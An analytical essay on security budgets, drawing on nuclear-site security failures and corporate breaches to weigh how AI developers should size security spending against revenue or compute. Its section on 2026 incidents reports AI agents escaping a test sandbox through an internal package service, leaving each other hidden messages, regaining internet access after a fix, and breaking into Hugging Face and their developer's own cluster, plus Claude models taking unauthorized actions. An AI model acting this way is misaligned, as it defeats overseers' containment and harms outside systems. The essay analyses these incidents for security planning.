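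Shortly after the break-in, federal inspectors planned to give a sample of the guards a written test. The day before, an inspector found a copy in a guard official's patrol vehicle, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General. The contractor had received the test for comments without detailed instructions to keep it secret, and inspectors had to rewrite it. The office's *Special Report* linked the incident, like the break-in, to weaknesses in how NNSA supervised its contractors. In 2004, the same office had reported a similar problem at Y-12, where guards saw computer simulations of the attack before a 2003 exercise.

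If a site's staff know the test questions in advance, the site can pass every test without finding the gaps in its defenses, and its budget will not include money to fix them.

Oak Ridge Today (2012) reported that NNSA temporarily suspended nuclear operations at Y-12 and gave the operator 30 days to explain why it should keep its contract. The agency later withheld about $12 million of the operator's fee. A court ordered the activists to pay about $53,000 for the damage, but that amount is a poor measure of the intrusion's total cost.

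At the time of the break-in, the site was spending $150 million a year on security, yet it had broken cameras and guards who did not treat an alarm as real. This doesn't show that the money was wasted, because the activists never had to get through the building's walls and vaults, and a better armed group might have met a different response.

### The missing disks at Los Alamos

In July 2004 Los Alamos couldn't find two computer disks that its records listed as containing classified information. A laser also injured a student's eye that month. The laboratory's director stopped nearly all work, and some activities didn't restart until early 2005.

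Investigators concluded in January 2005 that the disks had never existed, although staff had created bar codes for them and entered the codes in the inventory. The investigators still found serious weaknesses in how the laboratory tracked classified media, and NNSA cut the management fee of the University of California, which ran Los Alamos, by about two thirds.

GAO later found that the full cost of the shutdown would never be known because the laboratory hadn't tracked it separately. The laboratory estimated about $120 million and NNSA about $370 million. Even without adjusting for inflation, those estimates are 0.8 to 2.4 times what Los Alamos received for site security in 2026. Most of the cost was the time of people who couldn't do their usual work, so it wouldn't appear in a security budget, and neither would the cost of Anthropic's delayed training run.

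In October 2006, police searching a home in Los Alamos for drugs found hundreds of pages of classified documents, on paper and a USB drive, that a contractor's employee had taken home. The laboratory didn't know about these copies. Its records had also been wrong in 2004, when the inventory listed two disks that didn't exist. Accurate records and blocked USB ports would have cost little compared with the shutdown.

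### Metal, designs and model weights

NNSA spends most of its security budget on keeping people away from nuclear material. A thief would have to reach the material, carry it past armed guards and get it off the site, and the next inventory should show that it is missing. An attacker can copy model weights over a network without entering the site, and the original file stays in place. A fence helps protect weights mainly by keeping people away from the machines, and knowing how many attackers could climb it does little to help a developer estimate how many could copy the weights remotely.

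Weapon designs are a closer parallel.

| | Plutonium | Weapon designs | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a thief copy it? | No | Yes | Yes |
| When does the owner notice? | At the next inventory, if not before | Perhaps never | Perhaps never |
| Who needs it for daily work? | A few handlers | Designers and factories, on closed networks | Researchers, and customers who reach the model over the internet |
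| How small can a useful theft be? | Kilograms | A few pages | Usually the whole file, often terabytes |
| How long does it stay valuable? | Decades | Decades | Until newer models overtake it |

An insider has already copied files at Los Alamos. During the 1990s Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at the laboratory, moved weapon design codes from its classified computers to its open network and then onto portable tapes. He had legitimate access, so guards and fences did not stop him. He pleaded guilty in 2000 to one count of mishandling defense information. The government never proved that he had given the files to anyone, and it did not recover all the tapes.

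NNSA now links its sites through a classified network on which staff can use remote desktops, so files can stay on the server while people work on them. An AI developer could give its researchers similar access to model weights. However, it would still have to use those weights to serve customers all day, while a weapons design laboratory has no public service that depends on its secrets.

The agency's unclassified systems are less well isolated. In 2006 officials disclosed that a hacker had copied the names and social security numbers of 1,502 people from a file at an NNSA office in Albuquerque, a theft that armed guards could not have prevented. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Special Inquiry Report Relating to the Department of Energy's Response* (2006) examined why senior officials, including the secretary of energy, had not been fully informed earlier.

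### The cost of protecting designs

The protection of weapon designs has no budget account of its own. The closest budget lines are information security, which includes control of classified documents and searches for listening devices, and cybersecurity. Together they came to $437 million in 2026, or 2.1% of the weapons budget, and the department requested $512 million for 2027. Adding personnel security, which covers clearance administration and badges, raises the 2026 total to $513 million, or 2.5%.

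These totals are too high in some ways because they include cybersecurity for factory controls and payroll records, and too low in others because they leave out guards and locked buildings, which protect both designs and material.

Livermore and Sandia provide a second estimate. Neither still holds Category I or II material, so their security budgets pay mainly for protecting secrets, staff and smaller quantities of material. Livermore's security account was $101 million in 2026. Adding its whole IT and cybersecurity budget, which certainly overstates security spending, gives $185 million, or 7.0% of the department's funding for the site. For Sandia, the security account alone was $95 million, or 3.0% of the department's funding, and adding IT and cybersecurity gives $158 million, or 4.9%.

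Livermore has roughly 9,000 employees, so it spends between $11,000 and $21,000 per employee on security. Anthropic's security staff cost an estimated $85 million to $170 million, or $16,000 to $32,000 for each of the company's 5,300 employees. The ranges overlap, but Anthropic's is a rough estimate that leaves out guards and software. Livermore also has protections that a developer can't buy. Its employees undergo government background checks, and federal law makes it a crime to give nuclear weapon designs to unauthorized people, even if the designs were never marked classified.

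## Spending increases after breaches, and whether they show earlier underinvestment

Nuclear sites can use mock attacks to find weaknesses in their security, but many companies discover theirs only after a breach. Microsoft put thousands of engineers on security after hackers stole its signing key, and OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security after its own models broke into another company. These responses may suggest that the companies had been spending too little on security, but they don't prove it.

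### The argument and its weak points

The argument runs as follows:

1. The company raised its security spending sharply after a breach.
2. The risk it faced was the same before the breach as after it.
3. The extra spending is worth what it costs.
4. So the old level of spending was too low.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but each premise can be false. Suppose a company believes it has a 1% chance each year of a breach that would cost $1 billion. It turns down a $20 million-a-year program that would halve that chance, because the program would save only $5 million a year on average. After a breach, investigators find that the chance had been 10% all along. At that risk the program would save $50 million a year on average, so the company buys it. The old budget was too low for the true risk, but the managers had made a sensible decision given what they believed. To blame them,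 a critic would have to show that they could have known better. If the chance instead rose from 1% to 10% because attackers got better tools, the old budget wasn't too low even in hindsight.

The extra spending may also not be worth its cost, since a regulator may have imposed it or the company may want to reassure customers. Some of it may be one-time repair work. A company that skips $10 million of maintenance a year for five years and then spends $50 million catching up underinvested by only $10 million a year. The comparison should exclude fines, legal fees and compensation, because they don't protect anything.

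Finally, the old budget may have been large enough but badly spent.

### JPMorgan, Equifax and T-Mobile

| | JPMorgan Chase | Equifax | T-Mobile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach | 2014, contact details of 76 million households and 7 million small businesses | 2017, data on about 147 million people | 2021, data on about 76 million people |
| Security spending before | $250 million a year | about $250 million over three years | not published |
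| Spending after | nearly $600 million in 2018 | an extra $1.25 billion on technology and security, 2018 to 2020 | an extra $150 million over 2022 and 2023 |
| Who decided | Management | Management, with a minimum later set by a settlement | A settlement |
| Penalties and compensation | – | $575 million to $700 million | $350 million, and a later penalty of $15.75 million |

JPMorgan's $250 million figure dates from April 2014, months before the bank discovered the intrusion, and the plan to double it within about five years followed in October. Spending was already rising, from about $200 million in Jamie Dimon's letter of April 2013. If that was the budget for 2013, spending was growing by 25% a year and at that rate would have reached $610 million in 2018 without any breach. If it was the budget for 2012, growth was about 12% a year, and spending would have reached about $390 million.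 Two figures are weak evidence of a trend, but on these readings the breach explains between none and 60% of the increase.

The hackers reportedly used an employee's stolen login on a server that the bank had neglected to upgrade to two-factor authentication. The missed upgrade is better evidence of a gap than the budget is, though upgrading one server would have cost a tiny fraction of $250 million.

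Equifax, which keeps credit records, had a generous security budget compared with those in the surveys. Its former chief executive told Congress that it had spent $250 million on security over three years, nearly 3% of revenue and about four times the IANS average. The hackers got in through a known flaw in web software, months after a free fix became available. A device that should have detected the data leaving couldn't inspect encrypted traffic because a certificate had expired. When staff renewed the certificate, they saw suspicious traffic at once. More money might have paid for people to check that such repairs happened, but the case looks more like bad management than a small budget.

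The $1.25 billion comes to about $417 million a year, five times the earlier security spending, but it also paid for moving Equifax's systems to the cloud, so the figures aren't directly comparable. A court settlement later required the company to spend at least $1 billion on security and related technology over five years. That minimum averages $200 million a year, less than half the rate Equifax had already planned, so the requirement may have changed little.

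T-Mobile's extra $75 million a year was about 0.09% of its revenue of roughly $80 billion. Because the company hadn't published its earlier budget, outsiders can't tell whether this was a large increase or whether T-Mobile would have spent the money anyway. In late 2022, while the extra spending was under way, another intruder began taking data on 37 million accounts.

In 2024 T-Mobile settled with the Federal Communications Commission over several breaches. It agreed to pay a $15.75 million penalty and to invest the same amount in security over two years. The commission called the investments long overdue and expected the required changes to cost about ten times the penalty. Regulators also count harm to customers that the company doesn't pay for, so T-Mobile's old budget could have been too low for its customers but about right for its shareholders, at least until the settlements made breaches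 more expensive.

### Studies of what companies do after a breach

Individual cases can't separate the effect of a breach from a trend that affects every company. Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to do this in a 2021 working paper that matched data breaches with online job advertisements. They compared changes in advertising at breached companies with those at other companies over the same period. Breached companies advertised more cybersecurity jobs afterwards, but also more legal and public relations jobs.

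Reputation seems to matter in hospitals too. Choi and Johnson (2019) found that American hospitals' yearly advertising spending was 64% higher after a breach, although the estimate has a wide margin of error. If a hospital hires security staff and buys advertising in the same year, some of the security spending may also be meant to improve its image.

Extra security can do harm as well. Choi, Johnson and Lehmann (2019) studied 3,025 American hospitals from 2012 to 2016, again comparing breached hospitals with the rest. In the three years after a breach, patients waited up to 2.7 minutes longer for an electrocardiogram, and the share of heart attack patients who died within 30 days rose by up to 0.36 percentage points. They attribute this to new security measures, such as stricter logins, slowing staff down. They didn't observe those measures directly, so other disruption after a breach could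 be part of the cause. If they are right, some hospitals added security whose benefits didn't justify the expense and the harm to patients.

Kwon and Johnson (2014) came closer to testing whether companies should have spent earlier. Using data on 2,386 American healthcare organizations, they estimated how the risk of a security failure changed with investments made before a failure and in response to one. Early investments were associated with fewer failures and were more cost-effective than investments made in response. The advantage shrank when an outside requirement had forced the organization to invest. This partly supports the underinvestment argument, but well-run organizations may both invest early and have fewer failures for other reasons.

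These studies mostly concern personal data and medical records. None measures how much a company should spend to stop a state from copying its secrets.

### The incidents of 2026

The AI developers' breaches were unusual because the companies' own models carried them out. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. The agents, AI models that carry out tasks on their own, were being tested for their hacking ability.

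The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet connection. But OpenAI let them reach Artifactory, an internal service for downloading software packages, which could reach the internet. In May, during earlier training runs, agents began leaving each other messages in Artifactory and found a way to make it send requests to the internet for them. Their activity caused an outage on July 4. OpenAI's security team rebuilt the service, but the agents had regained internet access by July 8. They found Hugging Face passwords that users had exposed online, exploited unknown flaws in the site's software, and took control of servers there between July 11 and 13. They then attacked OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster.

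An internal team had noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't grasp their significance. As at Y-12, the company had a warning and failed to act on it. Hugging Face also noticed the attack before OpenAI did. OpenAI's systems raised an alarm on July 19, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026), however, cites Reuters sources who said that OpenAI learned of the attack from that disclosure.

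OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so this is weaker evidence of earlier underinvestment than the fact that the company already had monitors on many training runs and hadn't switched them on for these tests.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The models had internet access because an outside company's test environment was misconfigured. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorized actions there. According to a follow-up letter to Anthropic published by the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress,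 the earliest of Anthropic's own incidents dated from April, and the company missed it for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its failure.

### The engineers who moved to security

Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). That is 2.8% of the 5,300 employees it had in September. At $320,000 each, they cost about $48 million a year, but Anthropic's main sacrifice, like Microsoft's, was their work on products. Reliability engineers mainly keep a service running, so probably fewer than 150 work on security in the strict sense.

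OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that the company "took 25% of our production engineers and put them to securing ourselves". The Reuters report in The Indian Express, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, dates the move to August. OpenAI hasn't said how many production engineers it has.

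OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* reports that more than 250 people took part in a company-wide security sprint, a short period of intense work. That total includes researchers and the existing security team as well as the quarter of production engineers who were reassigned, so it can't be used to work out how many production engineers OpenAI has.

### Whether the developers had underinvested

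The timing of Anthropic's move weakens the underinvestment argument. Fortune (2026) reported that the engineers began moving in April, and Anthropic didn't start the review that uncovered its incidents until July 23, so the discovery can't have caused the move. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, is a more likely reason. If so, the company was reacting to a real change in risk, since attackers could expect to have similar tools soon.

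Brockman makes a similar case for OpenAI. In *The Defender's Window*, he wrote that the Hugging Face incident showed "we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models". When the Stratechery interviewer asked why OpenAI hadn't acted sooner, he replied that a couple of months earlier it would have had much less capable models for the work and made much less progress. This is a fair answer for flaws that only an advanced model can find, but a poor one for the sandbox, because OpenAI had connected it to Artifactory itself and didn't need a new model to check what Artifactory could reach. Brockman also said that OpenAI had started thinking about a more secure sandbox in the first quarter of 2026 and had built one. So the company foresaw the danger and invested in a defense, but hadn't secured the tests that went wrong.

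The Reuters report contains stronger evidence of underinvestment. Five people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI employees had raised security concerns, including to top leaders and the board, since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Some of them concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. Anyone with access to OpenAI's main code repository could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Three people said the company hadn't regularly reviewed the security of internal tools such as its sandboxes.

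The sources are anonymous, and people who warned of a problem may remember their warnings as clearer than they were. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security, keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories and now reviews its internal tools regularly. But if the account is broadly right, managers knew about these weaknesses for years and learned little from the breach. The argument that higher spending after a breach shows earlier underinvestment then holds for access controls and reviews, even if it fails for flaws that nobody could have found in 2025.

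The sprint also suggests that OpenAI had a backlog of security fixes. The company gathered existing reports of flaws into one list and closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. Some had probably been waiting for someone with time to fix them, though OpenAI doesn't say how long each had been open.

It isn't clear how much of the extra effort will last. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* describes the 150 engineers as seconded, which suggests that they may return to their old jobs. If they went back after six months, Anthropic would have spent about $24 million in staff time on what was mostly a repair. OpenAI says it is turning its sprint into a continuous operation in which AI agents find flaws and prepare fixes. The work could then continue after many of the 250 people have moved to other jobs, so a fall in headcount wouldn't necessarily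 mean weaker protection.

On November 2 OpenAI announced another sprint, this time with the security company Cathedral Systems. The announcement came after Reuters asked OpenAI to comment on its employees' warnings, so concern about its reputation may have influenced at least the timing. Both developers also had investors to reassure. Neither has said that a regulator ordered it to move engineers, although the Hugging Face incident drew scrutiny from officials up to the White House.

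### What the moves show about theft

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists theft of its models under security and harm that the models cause on their own under alignment. The incidents were alignment failures by that division, and Anthropic later wrote that its pre-release checks had not warned of misalignment this severe. A developer could protect its models very well against theft and still configure a test badly, or the reverse.

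Some of the changes help against both problems:

| Change in 2026 | Helps contain a model | Helps stop a person from stealing weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off most outbound internet traffic (Anthropic) | Yes | Yes, because a large file is harder to send out |
| Tighter control of access to weights (OpenAI) | Yes | Yes |
| Finding and fixing flaws across the company (OpenAI) | Yes | Yes, mainly against outsiders |
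| Monitoring models' reasoning (OpenAI) | Yes | Only if the thief works through one of the company's models |
| Training models to stop when a task is broken (OpenAI) | Yes | No |

In the Hugging Face incident, the agents started in a sandbox and ended with administrator access to a research cluster, which showed that the barriers inside OpenAI's network were weaker than the company had thought. A human thief with the same foothold could have tried the same route, but would have had to break in first, whereas OpenAI had started the agents inside its own systems.

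Attacks by outsiders are more direct evidence. According to the Reuters report, the security company Hacktron AI said three of its researchers used an Anthropic model to help them break into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts in July, and reached the main code repository. OpenAI says the repository doesn't contain its model weights. In late October, Cathedral said it had entered Anthropic's systems and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive model details. Anthropic said the data included some business contact information and basic user records. By then, Anthropic's engineers had been moving to security for about six months.

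Three researchers are far fewer than RAND assumes even for a criminal group (OC3). The weights may be much better protected than chat messages and code, but those messages and code often contain training methods. RAND's experts considered human spies the greatest threat to those methods. In October prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, a kind of threat that product engineers who fix software flaws can do little about.

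## Share of revenue or share of compute spending

The simplest way for a board to raise the security budget without waiting for a breach is to set it at a fixed percentage of a figure already in the accounts. An AI developer could use its revenue or its compute spending (chips, data centers and cloud capacity). The choice matters because Anthropic's revenue and compute spending have grown at very different rates.

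### The case for each

The case for revenue has three premises:

1. A company can sustain only the security spending that its sales will eventually pay for.
2. More sales usually mean more customer data to protect and more harm from an interruption.
3. Companies in every sector report revenue, so a developer's board can compare its share with that of a bank or a retailer.

The case for compute has four:

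1. Model weights and training methods are what an AI developer has to protect that most companies don't.
2. The developer uses compute to produce both, so compute spending roughly tracks how much there is to steal.
3. It pays for the compute before a model has any customers, when a thief can already copy the weights.
4. It signs contracts for compute well in advance, so its security team can plan.

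The fourth premise fits Anthropic well. The company buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Based on the amended filing, Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a private research firm, reports that the company had $69.8 billion in commitments due within a year at the end of September 2026. Nearly all of that is for computing, and it is more than three times what Anthropic spent on compute in the previous 12 months. A board that ties security spending to compute spending can start hiring before the new machines arrive, without relying on a sales forecast as it would have to if it used revenue.

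Neither argument establishes what percentage to spend on security. For a share of revenue, a board can use the 0.69% average from the IANS survey, though most of the companies surveyed prepare for attacks by criminals rather than states. There is no published survey average for a share of compute spending. The calculations below use 1% for both only because it makes them easy to compare.

### Both ratios on Anthropic's accounts

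The half-year figures in the table come from Tom's Hardware, and the third-quarter figures for 2026 come from Sacra. The third-quarter figures for 2025 are Sacra's nine-month totals minus the figures for the first half of that year.

| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | 1% of revenue | 1% of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.16 billion | $2.33 billion | $11.6 million | $23.3 million |
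| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $8.95 billion | $163 million | $89.5 million |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $1.38 billion | $2.05 billion | $13.8 million | $20.5 million |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | $9.86 billion | $170 million | $98.6 million |

Between the two half-years, revenue grew 14-fold and compute spending grew less than fourfold. The compute rule gives a security budget twice as large as the revenue rule does in 2025, but little more than half as large in 2026. The revenue rule began to give the larger budget in the first quarter of 2026, when revenue reached $4.7 billion and compute spending was about $3.4 billion.

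Suppose Anthropic had spent $23.3 million on security in the first half of 2025, equal to 2% of its revenue and 1% of its compute spending. A year later, a budget fixed at 2% of revenue would have grown to $326 million, and one fixed at 1% of compute spending would have grown to $89.5 million. At most one of these rules could have matched the company's needs in both periods.

The accounts don't show which rule came closer. Anthropic's models became better at hacking during that time and probably more attractive to thieves, so its need for security almost certainly rose. The company's valuation rose about sixteenfold, from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion in May 2026. That is close to the growth in revenue, but investors were paying for expected sales, and spies' interest in the model weights need not grow at the same rate.

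Hiring is a practical limit on the revenue rule. If all the money went on staff at $320,000 each, 1% of revenue would have paid for about 70 security employees in the first half of 2025 and about 1,020 a year later. The compute rule would have paid for about 145 and 560. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic's workforce grew by about 170% in the year to September 2026, which means the company gained roughly 3,300 people. Under the revenue rule, more than a quarter of them would have had to work in security. A company that can't find that many specialists would have to spend the rest of the money on software and consultants or leave it unspent.

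Compute spending can be less steady than revenue. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, compute spending rose by about 78%, while revenue rose by 47%. Much of the increase in compute spending came from expensive short-term contracts.

### OpenAI's reported accounts

OpenAI hasn't filed its accounts publicly. The journalist Ed Zitron saw audited statements for 2025, which the Financial Times verified, and published the main figures in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025* on Where's Your Ed At. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, treats these figures as "reported, not filed". Reports put the net loss at either $38.5 billion or $60.4 billion, but they agree on revenue and operating costs, the only figures used in the ratios.

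The published figures don't give total compute spending. The nearest substitute for 2025 is the $17.2 billion that OpenAI paid Microsoft, its main cloud supplier. Of this, $10.59 billion was for research and $6.05 billion was for serving customers, according to *OpenAI, adding it up* (capefearadvisors). The $17.2 billion leaves out other suppliers and may include services other than computing. To compare years, the table also adds research and development, which includes researchers' pay, to the cost of revenue, which is mainly the cost of running models for customers. The figures for both years come from *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (Jacobs).

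| OpenAI | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of revenue | $37 million | $131 million | 3.5-fold |
| 1% of research, development and cost of revenue | $105 million | $267 million | 2.6-fold |
| 1% of total operating costs | $125 million | $340 million | 2.7-fold |
| 1% of payments to Microsoft | – | $172 million | – |

The choice of ratio matters much less here. If OpenAI had set security budgets as fixed shares of revenue and of technology costs, and the two had been equal in 2024, the revenue-based budget would have been about 1.4 times the other in 2025. At Anthropic it would have been 3.6 times as large after a year. The two rules diverge most when sales grow quickly, and in an ordinary year a board could use either with similar results.

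The two developers also looked fairly similar in 2025. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft equaled 132% of its revenue. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026), or 160% of its revenue. If each had spent 1% of these sums on security, that would have been 1.3% of revenue at OpenAI and 1.6% at Anthropic, about twice the IANS average or a little more.

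### Revenue and the threat can move separately

Anthropic had revenue of $41 million in 2023 and $386 million in 2024, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). One percent of the 2023 figure is $410,000, enough to pay for one security engineer and some software. The company was already training models in 2023, so it had weights to protect.

Anthropic's security spending in 2024 shows how little revenue has to do with a young developer's needs. That May, at most about 75 people worked in what the company counted as security-adjacent areas. At $320,000 each, they would have cost $24 million a year. That is about 6% of the year's revenue, or nine times the IANS average, yet Anthropic was still working on its defenses against non-state attackers. Business Standard reported that compute spending tripled in 2025, which implies about $2.4 billion for 2024, so the $24 million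 was about 1% of compute spending. The estimate is generous, because security-adjacent staff may spend only part of their time on security.

Investors paid for those employees. In 2024 Anthropic's revenue covered about 11% of its operating costs. By the end of June 2026 it had raised $141 billion and still had about $131 billion, as thezvi noted. Its share sale in November raised roughly $79 billion more before fees, based on the price and number of shares in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). Investors' money has mattered far more than sales for most of Anthropic's history, though over decades sales may determine what a developer can afford.

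Revenue can also change without changing how valuable a model's weights are to a foreign state. Anthropic estimated that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Sacra. Under the 1% rule, security spending would have fallen by about $6 million. The loss of a large customer would have a similar effect. Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year. About 79% of revenue came from usage-based charges, which customers without a minimum commitment can reduce quickly. If a customer with 5% of revenue had left at the start of the year, the rule would have cut security spending by about $17 million over nine months.

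Accounting can also change the ratio. Suppose customers buy $10 billion of access to a developer's models through a cloud company, which keeps 20%. The developer reports $10 billion in revenue and a $2 billion selling cost if it counts as the seller, or $8 billion in revenue if the cloud company does. The developer keeps $8 billion either way, but 1% of its revenue is $100 million in the first case and $80 million in the second. Anthropic uses the first method, recording its partners' cut as a marketing cost.

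Revenue is a better guide than compute spending to how much a developer should spend on protecting customers' accounts, prompts and documents. A developer with ten times as many customers has more logins to check and more data to lose, but it also earns more to pay for security. A developer could reasonably set this part of its security budget as a share of revenue, as a bank might, and budget separately for protecting weights and training methods.

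### What compute spending includes

Compute spending covers both training models and serving them to customers, but serving doesn't make a model more capable. Anthropic uses one shared pool of machines for both and hasn't disclosed the split. Tom's Hardware estimated that serving paying customers took at most 27% of compute spending in the first half of 2026, compared with at most 44% a year earlier. If a popular model needs twice as many chips to serve its customers, the 1% rule doubles that part of the security budget, even though a thief still needs only one copy of the same model file.

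Serving more customers does increase the risk of theft, however, because each group of machines that serves them holds a copy of the weights, often in another company's data center. The extra cost of security is probably small if the developer uses the same protected design everywhere, and larger if it adds a new supplier or type of chip. Anthropic uses four families of chips from several suppliers, and all of those suppliers must keep its weights safe.

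Outsiders can't easily separate the cost of serving models from other costs. Sacra puts OpenAI's cost of running models in 2025 at $8.4 billion, more than the $7.5 billion total cost of revenue in the company's audited accounts. Sacra's figure may include the cost of serving free users, which a company can record outside cost of revenue.

Chip prices also affect the ratio. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term capacity that was significantly more expensive than capacity under multi-year contracts, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). If the premium was 50%, the same machines would have cost $3.3 billion under longer contracts. A security budget set at 1% of the quarter's compute spending would then have been $82 million instead of $99 million, so booking too little capacity in advance would have added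 $17 million to it.

A canceled contract would have the opposite effect. Anthropic's agreement with SpaceXAI is worth about $3.1 billion a month once all the machines are running, and either side can end it on 90 days' notice after early 2027. If that happened and Anthropic didn't replace the machines, a 1% rule would cut security spending by about $31 million a month, even though the company would still hold every model it had trained on them. A board that bases its security budget on compute spending should therefore not let the budget fall automatically when compute spending does.

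In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that three developers used less than half of even their research computing for the final training of released models. The rest went on experiments, synthetic training data and models that the companies never released.

| Developer and period | Research compute spending | Share used for final training runs |
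|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

These shares are uncertain because Denain and Wu had to assume how efficiently MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, used their chips and how much an hour on one chip cost. They assumed between $1.50 and $3, so the estimated cost of the same training run could double depending on the price used.

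A security budget based only on final training runs would be very small. One percent of OpenAI's spending on final runs in 2024 would have been about $5 million, compared with $50 million for all its research computing. Using all research computing is more sensible because experiments teach researchers which methods work, and a thief who learned those methods could skip much of the same search. But that total also includes experiments that taught researchers nothing, so a developer that wasted $500 million on a failed idea would raise its security budget by $5 million with nothing more to protect.

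Efficient developers have the reverse problem, because spending less on compute reduces their security budgets. Suppose two companies train equally capable models, one with $4 billion of compute and the other with $2 billion. Under the 1% rule, their security budgets are $40 million and $20 million. The two models' weights would be worth about the same to a thief, but the second company also has better training methods to protect, with half the budget. I consider this the most serious objection to basing security budgets on compute spending, because the methods rivals would most like to have get the least protection.

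### Fixed costs and smaller developers

Any percentage also runs into the fixed costs that help push up small companies' ratios in the surveys. A developer that keeps valuable weights secret might need at least these protections, at invented prices:

| Yearly cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| Two people watching for intrusions around the clock (10 employees) | $3.2 million |
| Engineers for access controls, servers and software checks (20 employees) | $6.4 million |
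| Outside testers | $2.4 million |
| Equipment and software for an isolated network | $8.0 million |
| Total | $20.0 million |

Suppose that every extra dollar of compute then adds half a cent of security costs, for instance for guards and monitoring. The share of compute spending that a developer needs is:

security ÷ compute = ($20 million ÷ compute) + 0.5%

| Compute spending | Security needed | Share of compute |
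|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $21 million | 10.5% |
| $2 billion | $30 million | 1.5% |
| $20 billion | $120 million | 0.6% |

At a flat rate of 1%, the smallest developer would have $2 million for security, less than a tenth of what it needs, while the largest would have $80 million more than it needs. Comparing the percentages they spend would also be misleading, because the smallest developer's percentage is more than 17 times the largest developer's for the same protection.

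One percent of revenue or compute spending would be a small sum at MiniMax and Z.ai. The research organization Epoch AI took both companies' revenue and costs from their stock market listing documents. Scaled up to a full year, the 2025 figures are about $71 million in revenue and $240 million in compute spending for MiniMax, and $54 million and $384 million for Z.ai. One percent of revenue would pay for about two security employees at each company, at American salaries. One percent of compute spending would be $2.4 million at MiniMax and $3.8 million at Z.ai. The $20 million program would take 4.8% of MiniMax's total costs and 3.2% of Z.ai's.

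Neither company necessarily needs that program. Both have published most of their models, so they have fewer secret weights to guard, and Chinese salaries may be lower. A small developer can also rent some of the fixed protections from a cloud provider, which spreads the cost over many customers. But if it trains a model that a state would want to steal and keeps the weights private, it faces an attacker as capable as the one a large developer would face.

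### Possible repairs

A board could change the ratio's denominator or add a minimum. The table applies several such rules to Anthropic. Total operating cost is revenue plus the operating loss, and the research figures are Tom's Hardware's lower estimates of spending on training, research and internal use.

| Rule | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of research compute | $12.0 million | $59.3 million | 4.9-fold |
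| 1% of total operating cost | $33.0 million | $170 million | 5.1-fold |
| $10 million plus 0.5% of all compute | $21.7 million | $54.8 million | 2.5-fold |

Setting the security budget as a share of research compute spending removes the effect of customer demand, but not of chip prices or efficiency. At Anthropic, such a budget would have grown faster than total compute spending, because research took a rising share of the machines. Anthropic's staff would have to supply the research figure, since outsiders have only estimates. The staff could also change the figure by relabeling an internal use of Claude as research or as ordinary office work.

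Total operating cost is easier to find, and it exists before a company has sales. It also covers staff, so a developer that achieves more with skilled researchers and fewer chips is at less of a disadvantage. But it includes costs unrelated to security. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's operating costs were $17.5 billion, of which about $2 billion was a non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. If security spending were set at 1% of operating costs, that charge would have added about $20 million to the security budget. Estimates made before a company files its accounts can also be far off. Epoch AI used press reports to estimate Anthropic's 2025 expenses at $9.7 billion, but Anthropic later reported $12.65 billion in its filing.

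Measuring security by its share of employees, as in Anthropic's earlier 5–10% range, avoids the effects of chip prices and accounting charges. However, Anthropic's workforce grew more slowly than the rest of its business. One percent of the workforce was about 20 people in September 2025 and 53 a year later, or 2.7 times as many. Revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to more than $6.6 million in that year, so if 8% of employees worked in security at $320,000 each, their cost would have fallen from 1.8% of revenue to 0.4%.

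Headcount may also become a worse measure as AI does more of the work. Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, Financial Express reported. Software agents don't count as employees, but they need access to code and machines, and someone has to limit and monitor that access. Agents can also do security work, so a drop in security staff as a share of employees doesn't necessarily mean weaker protection.

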